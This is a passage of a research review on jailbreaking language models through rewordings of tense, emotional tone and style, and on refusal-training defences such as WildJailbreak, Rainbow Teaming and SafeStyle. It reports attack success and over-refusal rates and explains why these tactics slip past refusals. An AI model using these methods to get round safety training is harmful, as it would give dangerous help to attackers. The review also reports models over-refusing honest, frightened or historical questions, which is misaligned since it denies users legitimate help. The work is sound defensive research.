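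It is less clear how far the transfer went. A random split of 100 behaviours in ten categories leaves most categories in both the training and test sets, so the test requests were new but mostly covered familiar subjects. The experiment also tested only one type of rewording on one model, which is now obsolete. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not report results for the fine-tuned model on future-tense questions, which had jailbroken the model on 25% of requests before fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether its refusals extended to a similar rewording.

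The over-refusal figures may miss the people this training is most likely to harm, those asking honest questions about history. A model trained this way might be especially quick to refuse them, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion do not report testing the 100 harmless prompts in the past tense. Unlike later work, they did not add harmless requests resembling harmful ones to the training data. Another weakness is the single fixed apology, which gives the model no reason for refusing that might help it tell harmful questions from honest ones. Some later methods train on explanations instead.

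Tone could be easier to handle than tense in one respect. A question about the past often has a legitimate historical answer, so changing the tense partly changes what the user is asking for. A harmful request in a different tone still asks for the same thing, so the model should refuse it as it would the plain version. But there are many tones to cover. If each of Panda and Rai's eleven tones needed 394 refusals, a developer would need about 4,300. With those refusals as 5% of the fine-tuning data, the full dataset would have about 87,000 examples.

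It might need far fewer if refusals learned in one tone carry over to others. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest, but did not test, that refusal training carries over between languages because models represent the same idea similarly in each, whereas different tenses need different representations. If this is right, refusals are more likely to carry over between tones if a model represents a frightened request as the plain request plus fear than if it represents it as something else.

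### The same recipe on four open models

*ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) repeated the 5% and 30% mixes on four open models. It measured over-refusal on the hard subset of OR-Bench, so its over-refusal rates aren't comparable with those above. Each cell gives the past-tense ASR, then over-refusal.

| Model | Untrained | 5% refusals | 30% refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% / 28.9% | 21% / 50.8% | 3% / 80.3% |
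| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% / 12.9% | 47% / 38.8% | 0% / 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% / 70.5% | 0% / 89.0% | 0% / 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28% / 43.5% | 21% / 57.9% | 8% / 91.8% |

The 5% share of refusals that stopped every attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo barely helped Qwen and tripled its over-refusal. The number of refusals may partly explain the difference. Park and colleagues fixed the total at 1,000 examples for Llama and Qwen and 5,000 for Gemma and OLMo, so a 5% mix held about 50 refusals for Qwen and 250 for Gemma, compared with 394 in the original experiment. The number can't fully explain the results, because OLMo had as many refusals as Gemma and improved much less. Still, a developer who copies the percentage but not the number of refusals may get a very different result.

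Qwen's 0% at the 30% share isn't useful as a defence, because the model refused OR-Bench's toxic prompts and the harmless ones that resemble them at nearly the same rate (99.5% and 98.5%). These results also can't confirm that the refusals transfer to new requests, because Park and colleagues took both the training and the test prompts from JBB-Behaviors.

They measured capability loss, which the original experiment left out. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, three of the models lost about two points or less. Gemma fell from 72.2% to 43.1% with the 5% mix, but only to 65.1% with the 30% mix. If the refusals had caused the drop, the 30% mix, with six times as many, should have lowered the score more. The fine-tuning settings or the ordinary conversations are more likely causes.

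Park and colleagues propose a more targeted method. They look for attention heads (components that carry information between parts of the text) that matter when a past-tense attack succeeds but not when it fails. They learn a rescaling of those heads' outputs that makes the model refuse, fine-tune the model on refusals with the rescaling in place, and then remove it. This cut the ASR to 8% on Llama and Qwen, 9% on OLMo and 19% on Gemma, with almost no change in MMLU. The side effects were milder than with the 30% mix, but over-refusal still rose sharply, from 28.9% to 66.8% on Llama and from 12.9% to 70.5% on Qwen.

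The Llama model trained with this method also became more resistant to two attacks unrelated to tense. Its ASR fell from 15% to 1% against optimised strings of text and from 30% to 15% against requests rewritten in formal logic. The training may have generalised, or the model may simply be refusing too much, since it also refused two thirds of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

Switching the heads off, without any training, lowered the ASR by 4 to 13 points, while switching off random heads lowered it by 1 or 2. So part of the past-tense weakness depends on a few identifiable components. A similar repair for tone would work only if the effect of tone also depended on a few components, and the large differences between tones in Panda and Rai's results give some reason to doubt that it does.

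### R2D2 and the limits of training on one attack

*HarmBench* (2024), the source of the harmful requests that Panda and Rai used, also introduced R2D2, a 7-billion-parameter model that underwent full adversarial training. The training used GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to find a string of text that makes a harmful answer more likely. At each of 500 steps, GCG improved eight attack prompts from a persistent pool of 180 against the current model, and an update then made the harmful answers less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. A third term in the loss rewarded good answers to ordinary conversations.

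GCG's ASR was 5.9% against R2D2 and 30% or more against the next most resistant models, which were from the Llama 2 family. The training helped less against attacks unlike GCG, including two in which another language model writes and refines the prompts. R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 6.5 for a similar model without the training.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured an ASR on R2D2 of 23% for direct requests and 98% for past-tense ones, the highest of the eight models in their main comparison. Future-tense questions reached 94%. The past-tense figure depends heavily on the judge, and was 56% when Llama-3 70B was the judge. The result doesn't show that training on optimised strings made the past-tense weakness worse, because R2D2 was also unusually weak against direct requests (no other model in the comparison exceeded 6%) and they didn't run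 the past-tense test on the same model without adversarial training. It does support Hu and colleagues' point that resistance to optimised attacks need not extend to ordinary language. Developers shouldn't expect this kind of training to protect against tone-based jailbreaks unless the training attacks include toned requests.

### Past-tense requests and newer models

All these figures are out of date for current products. *JailMeter* (2026), which re-ran eleven jailbreak methods on twelve Llama and GPT models, found that ASRs were generally lower on newer models. However, past-tense requests seem to have stayed effective for longer than many other jailbreaks.

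The first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were still vulnerable to past-tense requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured past-tense ASRs of 84% on o1-mini and 78% on o1-preview, although many of the answers were too general to be much use to an attacker. Summaries of the models' reasoning often described a request as possibly harmful but acceptable because it was historical. OpenAI's input filters had the same weakness, blocking 78% of present-tense requests but only 27% of past-tense ones.

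By August 2025, models still differed in how well they resisted past-tense requests. In a joint exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) tried about twenty jailbreak techniques on 60 forbidden questions. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were robust overall but most vulnerable to the past tense. OpenAI's o3 resisted it better, while the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied much more consistently. Changes of style alone had little effect on the Claude models, which suggests that a model can be vulnerable to changes of tense without being vulnerable to changes of style. OpenAI did not report separate rates for each technique, and it found that its automatic grader made many errors. Some of the successful jailbreaks also produced only mild answers. In one published example, the Claude models described discriminatory laws and propaganda that a history textbook would cover, whereas in another o4-mini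 gave detailed practical advice on deceiving inspectors.

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, give rates for three models from late 2025. They wrote 60 harmful prompts based on threats in West Africa, phrased them in different tenses, and collected one answer to each version. In English, the share of unsafe answers was:

| Model | Present | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
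| GPT-5.1 | 38.3% | 83.3% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.3% | 91.7% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 85.0% | 43.3% |

Each version was tried only once, so extra attempts can't explain the rise. But the high present-tense rates suggest caution about the prompts, because some concern topics, such as cheating in exams, that models often discuss anyway. A past-tense question about exam cheating may also deserve an answer. The study is therefore better evidence that tense still affected these models' decisions than of how often they would help with something dangerous. Image generators may have a similar weakness, since Mukhopadhyay (2026) found in *PAST2HARM* that past-tense requests were more effective than future-tense ones there too.

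A defence may not need past-tense examples. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports using only plain harmful prompts to train small reasoning models to think about safety. Their ASR on past-tense requests fell substantially, though the attack still often worked. The training helped less against WildJailbreak, a large collection of jailbreaks in many styles, and a larger set of safety-reasoning examples gave a similar ASR. The paper concludes that the training data needs adversarial prompts as well as plain ones.

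## Adversarial training on varied prompts: Rainbow Teaming and WildJailbreak

A model trained to refuse one rewording of a harmful request may not refuse another, so defending against changes in tone requires training prompts in many styles. Writing them by hand is slow, and automated attacks tend to repeat a few tricks that work. In 2024, Rainbow Teaming searched for prompts to fill a fixed grid of topics and styles, while WildJailbreak took its styles from real conversations and added harmless prompts in the same styles. The models they trained are now obsolete, but the two designs still explain most of what newer work gets right or leaves out.

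### Searching a grid of risks and styles

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, set up an archive with ten risk categories along one side, such as fraud and self-harm, and ten attack styles along the other. The styles include slang, misspellings, role-play, hypotheticals, authority manipulation and emotional manipulation. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt, the most effective one found so far for that risk in that style. The search repeats four steps:

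1. It picks a prompt from the archive at random and chooses a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt for the new risk category, then again for the new style.
3. A filter discards the result if it is too similar to the original, which happens about 24% of the time.
4. The target model answers, and a judge model compares that answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The new prompt takes over the cell if its answer is more harmful.

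Starting from prompts that already work is efficient, because a prompt that succeeds for fraud may need only small changes to succeed for hacking. The filter keeps near copies from filling the grid. Without it, the attack success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts were much more alike, which makes them worse training data.

The 92% is the share of prompts in the finished archive that drew a harmful answer from Llama 2-chat 7B, as judged by GPT-4. It isn't comparable with a single-attempt rate because the search kept the best of about 320 candidates per cell on average. The search ran for 2,000 rounds, usually with 16 prompts in each.

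A developer can't rely on an archive of prompts built against a weaker model. Prompts found against Mistral 7B worked on Llama 2-chat 7B only 1% of the time, even with four tries each.

### Fine-tuning Llama 2-chat on the archives

Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives against Llama 2-chat 7B, containing 1,500 prompts in total. They fine-tuned the model to refuse the 1,200 prompts in twelve of them and kept the other 300 for testing. A larger model, Llama 2-chat 70B, wrote the refusals.

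| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on the 300 test prompts, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| The same, judged by the safety classifier Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| ASR of PAIR, a different automated attack | 14% | 0% |
| ASR of a new search against the model | 92% | 39% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 41.2% | 40.5% |

An ASR of 0.3% is one success in 300. However, the test archives came from the same search and used the same ten styles, so this result does not show whether the training protects against a held-out style. PAIR, in which a language model writes and refines its own attacks, is a better test of this, but it rarely succeeded even before the training.

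The new search used the same ten styles and still found a working prompt for 39% of cells, because it could adapt to the retrained model. The fine-tuning had taught the model to refuse the kind of prompt that the old search found, but many others in the same styles still worked. For comparison, adding an old set of safety instructions to conversations with the model before fine-tuning cut the search's ASR to 51%, although it also made the model refuse some harmless questions. Samvelyan and colleagues expect that alternating between searching and training would reduce the 39% further, but they ran only one cycle.

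Emotional manipulation is the closest of the ten styles to tone, and accounts for 120 of the training prompts and 30 of the test prompts. GPT-4 judged only one of the 300 test prompts successful, so at most one of those 30 was. The 39% can't be broken down by style, so emotional prompts may have done better or worse than average in the second search.

The fine-tuning data contained no harmless prompts. On ordinary requests, an automatic helpfulness score fell only slightly, from 0.518 to 0.513. But Samvelyan and colleagues did not test harmless requests written in slang, framed as hypotheticals or phrased with emotional pressure, the kinds this training is most likely to make the model refuse.

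### WildJailbreak's four kinds of data

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) looked for tactics that people already used, instead of choosing ten styles in advance. It took prompts from two public sets of chatbot conversations, using only exchanges that an automatic moderation tool had flagged, and kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that drew harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model. GPT-4 identified 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics in these prompts, which the paper grouped into 5,700 distinct tactics. These involve style, grammar, formatting, genre and context, and include disguising harm as humour and blaming the model for refusing.

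The researchers used the tactics to build WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 prompts with target answers.

| | Plain | Adversarial style |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, paired with a refusal | 50,050 | 82,728 |
| Harmless, paired with a helpful answer | 50,050 | 78,706 |

GPT-4 wrote WildJailbreak's plain prompts. The harmless ones share keywords or sensitive topics with harmful ones, like the prompts in XSTest. Language models then made styled versions of each plain prompt, harmful or harmless, by applying two to seven randomly chosen tactics. Each styled harmful prompt kept the refusal written for its plain version, so the dataset trains models to respond the same way regardless of style.

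### A fearful tone in four cells

Suppose a carpet company wants its assistant to refuse questions about using bleach on wool and to answer questions about using cold water. It collects 400 questions of each kind, then makes a fearful version of every question by adding a sentence such as "I'm terrified I've ruined it."

| | Plain | Fearful |
|---|---|---|
| Bleach on wool (refuse) | 400 | 400 |
| Cold water on wool (answer) | 400 | 400 |

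The model should refuse half of the fearful questions and half of the plain ones, so a classifier that uses only tone is right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

If the 400 fearful questions about water are removed, every remaining fearful question gets a refusal. A classifier that refuses fearful questions and answers plain ones is then right for 800 of the 1,200 remaining examples, or 67%. A bigger problem is that two rules now fit all 1,200 examples: "refuse if the question mentions bleach" and "refuse if the question mentions bleach or the customer sounds afraid". The second rule gets 400 examples wrong in the full set of 1,600.

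A handful of fearful harmless examples may not be enough. With 40 of them instead of 400, the second rule is wrong for only 40 of 1,240 examples, or 3%. Fear appears in 50% of the questions to refuse and 9.1% of the questions to answer, so it is 5.5 times as common among the former. Suppose a customer asks about an unfamiliar cleaning product, and the wording alone suggests a 20% chance that the assistant should refuse. If the model treats tone as independent evidence, fear changes the odds to

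$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{0.5}{0.091}\approx 1.37$$

which is a probability of 58%. A model that refuses whenever the probability exceeds one half would answer the calm customer and refuse the frightened one, though both asked the same question.

Without the fearful questions about bleach, however, the rule "refuse if the question mentions bleach, unless the customer sounds afraid" fits the training data perfectly, and an assistant that learns it is vulnerable to a tone-based jailbreak. Panda and Rai offer a similar but untested explanation for why tone-based jailbreaks work, that safety examples are mostly neutral in tone.

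### Removing parts of WildJailbreak

The WildTeaming researchers tested the design by leaving out parts of the data. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has no chat training, on about 300,000 ordinary instructions with refusals removed. The full version added 50,000 prompts of each of the four kinds. In this table, the first three columns of results are attack success rates and the next two are over-refusal rates.

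| Safety data | Plain harmful (HarmBench) | Styled harmful | Human-written templates | Styled harmless | XSTest | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% | 49.5% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% | 8.8% | 49.7% |
| Both harmful kinds | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% | 10.0% | 49.3% |
| Both plain kinds | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% | 6.4% | 49.9% |
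| Plain harmful | 5.0% | 58.2% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 10.4% | 49.4% |
| Both styled kinds | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% | 6.8% | 49.7% |
| Styled harmful | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% | 7.2% | 49.8% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of styled harmless prompts. Adding them to the styled harmful ones cut over-refusal of styled harmless prompts from 54.8% to 2.8% and raised the ASR on styled harmful prompts by only 1.5 points. The 300,000 ordinary instructions had not prevented this over-refusal, presumably because few of them resembled jailbreaks.

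This problem barely showed up on XSTest. The model trained only on styled harmful prompts refused more than half of the harmless prompts in an adversarial style but only 7.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, a lower rate than the model trained on all four kinds of prompt. A developer who tested only attack success and XSTest could easily have chosen this model.

Adding styled harmless prompts to the training data also made the model more resistant to some attacks. The ASR of human-written templates from a separate collection fell from 44.3% to 16.0%. One explanation is that seeing harmless prompts in the same styles as harmful ones forced the model to look for harm instead of relying on style, which would help it when a style is unfamiliar. The larger number of training examples might also have helped. The templates may not have been entirely unfamiliar either, since WildJailbreak's tactics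 came from real users who may have used similar ones.

Training on plain prompts alone barely protected the model against styled ones, and training on styled prompts alone left it much weaker against plain ones. These results, like those of Klerings and colleagues, are a reason to keep refusals of plain prompts in the training data when adding refusals of toned ones.

Adding the safety data reduced general ability only slightly. MMLU scores stayed within half a point of those of the model trained without it, and the score on school mathematics fell from 35.0% to 33.0% with all four kinds of safety data. With 20,000 safety examples instead of 200,000, the model still had an ASR of only 4.3% on styled harmful prompts and refused 4.4% of styled harmless ones.

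These results are good evidence for the four-cell design but weaker evidence about tone, because the styled test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts and combine several tactics that often change far more than tone. Still, including styled harmless prompts is probably more important when the style is an emotional tone. Refusing half of the harmless questions wrapped in several jailbreak tactics would affect few people, since honest users rarely write that way, but many honest users write when they are frightened, upset or desperate.

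### Newer searches and attacker personas

Later searches try to cover more ground than a fixed grid with one attacker. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) argues that training a single attacking model limits the styles and risks it can cover. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, instead train one attacker to produce prompts in proportion to how toxic the resulting answers are. If $R(y)$ is the toxicity score that prompt $y$ earns, the attacker aims for

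$$\pi(y)=\frac{R(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z=\sum_{y'}R(y')$$

so it has a reason to find every kind of prompt that works, not just the best one. Their attacker found 134 distinct attacks, compared with 17 for an earlier version of the approach, and 92% of its attempts succeeded. They also report that its prompts made better training data against other methods' attacks. But without a grid, nothing guarantees emotional prompts a share of the search. If other attacks work better on the target model, the training set may contain few emotional ones.

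In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026) vary the attacker's persona. A language model invents attackers with different ages, jobs and ways of speaking, and the method searches for attack prompts separately for each one, using a few strategies such as persuasion or role-play. This comes closer to varying tone than many attacks do, because a persona changes the voice of a request, but it also adds a backstory and often an argument.

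They fine-tuned three models on 300 successful prompts, six for each of 50 harmful goals. The target refusals named the goal and the strategies used, so the training encouraged the models to detect manipulation as well as refuse. The ranges in the last column cover three attacking models.

| Model | HarmBench prompts refused | Ordinary prompts refused | Goals on which a persona search succeeded |
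|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | 36% → 99% | 2.0% → 8.5% | 100% → 34–76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% → 86% | 0.3% → 0.5% | 100% → 97–100% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 26% → 99% | 1.5% → 5.8% | 49–91% → 8–31% |

The result for Llama shows that a fixed test can reveal little about a model's resistance to a search. After training, the model refused 86% of the HarmBench prompts, yet the persona search still succeeded on nearly every goal, though it needed two to four times as many queries as before training. The paper's summary gives a refusal rate of 96–100% for all three models, which doesn't match the 86% it reports for Llama.

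Neither test used a held-out style. The HarmBench requests differed from those in training, and the second search used the same method and strategies as the first. The over-refusal test was also easy, because its 400 harmless prompts were ordinary instructions without personas. Morasso and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts. They attribute the rise in refusals of ordinary prompts to this and recommend adding harmless examples. In the WildJailbreak experiments, training only on harmful prompts led to 54% over-refusal of styled harmless prompts. Harmless questions asked by the same personas would therefore be the most useful addition.

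### Building several routes to refusal

Another option is to change how a model represents refusal instead of adding more styles to the training data. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, start from evidence that refusal often depends on a single direction in a model's internal activations. Removing that direction stops the model refusing, and all six jailbreaks they studied weakened it, by up to 83%.

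Their training finds such a direction, removes it from the activations, and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests without it. It then looks for the direction that the model now relies on, removes both, and repeats the process for up to ten rounds. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning all the directions found so far, the training replaces each activation $h$ on a harmful prompt with

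$$h' = h - QQ^{\top}h$$

On harmless prompts, training leaves the activations intact, and a second loss term penalises the model for drifting from its original answers. In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions after training raised the ASR on plain harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. When training had removed one direction at a time, the ASR in the same test reached 97%.

The training data contained 5,000 harmful prompts, 4,500 ordinary ones and 200 harmless ones from XSTest that resemble harmful requests. Coalson and Hong did not design it around the six jailbreaks they tested, so their results are evidence about unseen attacks. Across five models, the average ASR fell from 28.4% to 1.6%. For the attack most similar to a tone-based jailbreak, which rewrites requests using persuasion techniques, it fell from 4.2% to 0.2%. Repeated attempts were more successful. When an attacker could try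 7,200 random variations of each request, the ASR fell from 98% to 14% for Llama 2 7B and from 82% to 12% for Gemma 2 2B.

Coalson and Hong report that the trained models complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts, but this average understates over-refusal because it combines XSTest with ordinary instructions, which models rarely refuse. On XSTest alone, the average refusal rate rose from 7.6% to 20.4%, and Llama 2 7B refused 54% of prompts. The XSTest results cover only 50 prompts per model, and the training had included 200 others from the same benchmark. For a newer model, Granite 4.1 8B, however, refusals on XSTest fell from 6% to zero. Average accuracy on six general benchmarks fell by only half a point.

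If a frightened or flattering tone jailbreaks a model by weakening the same refusal direction, this method should help, even with tones missing from the training data. Coalson and Hong did not test that, and none of their harmless prompts was designed to sound emotional. Several routes to refusal could also worsen over-refusal if an upset tone activates one of them.

### How much variety the training data needs

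In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) make the best case for covering many styles. They argue that most new jailbreaks recombine a limited set of older skills, and that the more skills they catalogue, the better they can explain attacks outside the catalogue. They report that training on varied combinations of skills, instead of isolated attacks, greatly improves resistance to unseen attacks while keeping over-refusal low. They also report that both covering more skills and adding more data matter. For tone, this would favour training on mixtures such as fear with flattery, but only if tones combine the way jailbreak skills do.

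*AttentionSwitch* (November 2026) found little benefit from adding jailbreaks to the training prompts. Its defence, which selects and rescales a few attention heads, rejected an average of 96.4% of attacks when trained only on plain harmful prompts, and 96.6% when the training also included human-written and machine-optimised jailbreaks. Over-refusal was about 10% in both cases. In the WildJailbreak experiments, by contrast, training on plain prompts alone left the model open to most styled attacks.

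The difference may arise because WildTeaming taught refusal to a model that had never had chat training, whereas rescaling attention heads can draw on abilities a model already has. If so, a modern chat model may need fewer examples of refusing harmful prompts in varied tones than one would expect from WildJailbreak's numbers. Whenever its training includes such examples, it would still need harmless prompts in the same tones.

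## SafeStyle: refusal examples written in the style of the training data

In the WildJailbreak experiments, a model trained on a style only in harmful requests learned to refuse harmless requests in that style too. Conversely, if every training example in a style is harmless, the model may learn to answer harmful requests in that style. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this in many models and reproduced it by fine-tuning. Its proposed remedy, SafeStyle, adds a few refusals written in the same style as the rest of the training data. The paper is the most direct test of style-matched refusal examples so far. It covers formats and genres, such as lists and legal documents, whereas Panda and Rai studied emotional tones, such as fear and curiosity.

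### Style phrases in harmful requests

Many requests in safety benchmarks specify the form of the answer. In the harmless request "create a list of healthy snacks", the style phrase "create a list of" sets the format and "healthy snacks" is the subject. Xiao and colleagues took harmful requests from seven benchmarks and had GPT-4o cut each one down to its subject, using only words from the original. They dropped the 4% that GPT-4o couldn't shorten and tested 36 models on the remaining 2,134 requests, both with and without their style phrases.

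The attack success rate was higher with the style phrase in 32 of the 36. The rise was largest for Mistral models and small or absent for Llama and Gemma models. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted the rise.

However, shortening a request can remove content as well as style. "Healthy snacks" is barely a request, and a model might answer it with a definition. In one of the paper's examples, the shortened version left out the request for a working script. Some of the difference in ASR may therefore come from less specific requests getting vaguer answers.

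Xiao and colleagues avoid this problem in a smaller experiment that adds style phrases instead of removing them. They put 50 harmful subjects into six styles and tested the same 36 models. The ASR rose by an average of 28.7 percentage points for Shakespearean English, 13.4 for news stories, 10.2 for poems, 5.1 for legal documents, 3.5 for code and 1.5 for lists. The legal phrase raised it in only 16 of the models. So a style phrase alone can make a model more likely to answer, but how much depends heavily on the style.

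To explain the differences between models, Xiao and colleagues measured how much more attention each model placed on the style phrase than on the harmful subject. Models with a larger difference tended to have a larger rise in ASR (rank correlation 0.456, where 1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation is moderate, the models differ in many other ways, and researchers disagree about whether attention explains behaviour at all.

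The instruction-tuning data for the OLMo models is public, and style phrases that raised the ASR shared more two-word sequences with it than phrases in requests that the models still refused. This fits the idea that models learn to associate common phrases with harmless requests, but it's only a correlation.

### How harmless training data weakens refusal

Fine-tuning a model on entirely harmless data can damage its refusals. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 100 harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal representations. This raised the ASR from 0% to 71%, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples from the same dataset. The most damaging examples were often lists, bullet points or mathematics. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports the same weakness in a Llama 3 model, whose ASR reached 75.4%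 after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, while its other abilities suffered much less.

Xiao and colleagues suspected that style was part of the reason. They use the term superficial style alignment for the problem that a model trained on many harmless requests in one style learns to associate that style with harmlessness. To test this, they made several versions of a set of 1,000 harmless instructions. One version kept the original mixture of style phrases, and another removed them. Two others replaced them with the same request in every instruction, for a list in one version and a poem in the other. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B on each version and tested each copy on the 2,134 harmful requests in every style.

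All the harmless training raised the ASR, most sharply when the training and test styles matched. For example, a model trained on harmless requests for poems became especially likely to answer harmful ones. Training on lists raised the ASR most overall, including in other styles, and training on the original mixture raised it least. Adding instructions without a style phrase made the increase smaller, while moving the phrase from the start of the instruction to the end made little difference. The same pattern appeared with news stories and legal documents.

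The model had learned something about lists in general, beyond the words "Create a list". When Xiao and colleagues tested it on harmful requests that asked for a list in other words, the ASR still rose considerably. It rose much less for requests that began with "Create" but didn't ask for a list. If tone works similarly, fine-tuning on harmless messages from anxious customers could weaken refusals of harmful requests that sound anxious, even if the two share no phrases.

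### Fifty refusals in the matching style

SafeStyle has three steps:

1. The developer identifies the styles in the fine-tuning data. If every instruction asks for a poem, this is trivial. For a varied dataset, GPT-4o extracts the style phrases, and the method samples ten two-word sequences from them, favouring common ones.
2. The developer takes 50 harmful requests with refusals from an existing safety dataset and rewrites them to include those styles.
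3. The developer mixes the 50 examples into the fine-tuning data, which contained 10,000 instructions in the main experiments, and trains as usual.

The safety dataset comes from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), which turned 2,000 harmful questions into instructions and used GPT-3.5 to write safe responses, mostly refusals. The paper also found that models trained to refuse harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse them.

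The 50 refusal examples make up only 0.5% of the data, but their style determines which shortcuts fit the training data, as in the carpet company example. If all 10,000 harmless instructions ask for poems and none of the 50 harmful requests does, the rule "answer requests for poems and refuse everything else" fits all 10,050 examples. A model that follows this rule will write harmful poems. If the 50 harmful requests also ask for poems, the rule gets all 50 wrong.

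The pilot experiments fit this explanation. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 list or poem instructions and varied the style of the 50 refusals. Only refusals that matched the style of the instructions fully preserved the model's safety in both cases, though with list instructions, refusals in the original mixed phrasing or with no style phrase also lowered the ASR. Using more than 50 refusals lowered the ASR further but made the model's lists somewhat worse.

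### Matched refusals against other defences

The main experiments compare SafeStyle with five other defences on three models and six styles. The first adds the same safety data in its ordinary phrasing. The second, from *Do as I do (Safely)* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), uses a language model to paraphrase the safety data to resemble samples of the fine-tuning data. The third adds safety instructions to the system prompt after training, the fourth freezes the layers most involved in safety, and the fifth limits how far training can change the first few tokens of an answer, where refusals usually begin.

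The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. ASR is the percentage-point change from before fine-tuning, measured on harmful requests in the training style. Quality is the change in how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers over its own on harmless requests in that style, after correcting for length.

| Defence | ASR, poems | Quality, poems | ASR, legal | Quality, legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +39.4 | +16.8 | +56.7 | +19.7 |
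| Safety instructions | +11.2 | +16.3 | +31.0 | +19.6 |
| Frozen layers | +25.3 | +15.1 | +31.8 | +18.0 |
| Limited first tokens | +0.6 | +12.2 | −6.5 | +14.2 |
| Ordinary refusals | +16.6 | +16.9 | +9.6 | +17.3 |
| Paraphrased refusals | +22.4 | +17.1 | +8.6 | +17.0 |
| SafeStyle | −1.5 | +16.6 | −8.6 | +16.4 |

Ordinary refusals prevented a little over half of the damage from poem training. SafeStyle prevented all of it, and quality was only 0.3 points lower than with ordinary refusals. Legal training did more damage, and SafeStyle reduced quality more there, by 3.3 points relative to no defence. The difference between the defences was largest for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B. Its ASR rose by 70.5 points after legal training with no defence and by 44.5 with ordinary refusals, but fell by 6.4 with SafeStyle. The model's legal writing improved as much with SafeStyle as with ordinary refusals.

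With SafeStyle, the ASR ended below its starting point in all 18 combinations of model and style. Two safety classifiers used as alternative judges also ranked it best or joint best on Llama in every style. Matching the style of the training data didn't always matter, though. After list training, Llama's ASR fell by 3.2 points with ordinary refusals and by 3.6 with SafeStyle. The ordinary refusal data may already cover lists, since one of the few examples Bianchi and colleagues print is a request for a list.

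Of the other defences, limiting changes to the first tokens came closest to SafeStyle on safety. It kept the attack success rate near its original level in most cases, but it also restricted what the model could learn. Qwen's legal quality rose by 11.5 points with this defence and by 29.7 with SafeStyle.

The weak results for paraphrased refusals are harder to explain, because these refusals are also meant to match the fine-tuning data. Eiras and colleagues had found them very effective against malicious users who rewrite a harmless dataset to weaken refusals. In most of their tests on one such dataset, replacing 1% of the data with paraphrased refusals brought the ASR below 5%. In the newer comparison, they did about as well as ordinary refusals, but worse on Llama's poems. This may be because a free paraphrase often loses the request for a poem, whereas SafeStyle deliberately inserts it.

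If so, how closely the styles match matters a lot, and the single-style tests make matching easy because the refusals, the harmless instructions and the harmful test requests all use the same style phrase. Xiao and colleagues showed that the vulnerability extends to other ways of asking for a list, but they don't report the same test for the defence. Matched refusals might protect less well against a harmful request that asks for a poem in different words from those used in training.

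### Real datasets and a reasoning model

Fine-tuning data usually contains many styles, so Xiao and colleagues also tested the method on two public instruction sets, Dolly (about 15,000 examples) and Alpaca (about 52,000). They still used only 50 refusals and tested with the original harmful requests. The table shows the change in ASR in percentage points.

| Model | Data | No defence | Ordinary refusals | SafeStyle |
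|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Dolly | +29.5 | −1.0 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Alpaca | +17.8 | +4.0 | −1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | +41.6 | −3.7 | −4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | +4.8 | −0.8 | −4.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Dolly | +33.8 | −5.2 | −5.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Alpaca | −0.3 | −4.5 | −5.7 |

Adding refusals of any style greatly reduced ASR on Dolly, but matching their style to the training data reduced it by less than another point. If the true ASR is around 5%, sampling error on 2,134 requests is roughly one point either way, so this further reduction could be chance. Matching helped more on Alpaca, by 5.8 points for Qwen and 4.1 for Llama. A smaller gain on varied data would make sense if ordinary refusal examples fail mainly because the model learns to refuse based on their style, since style is a poor cue when the harmless examples also come in many styles.

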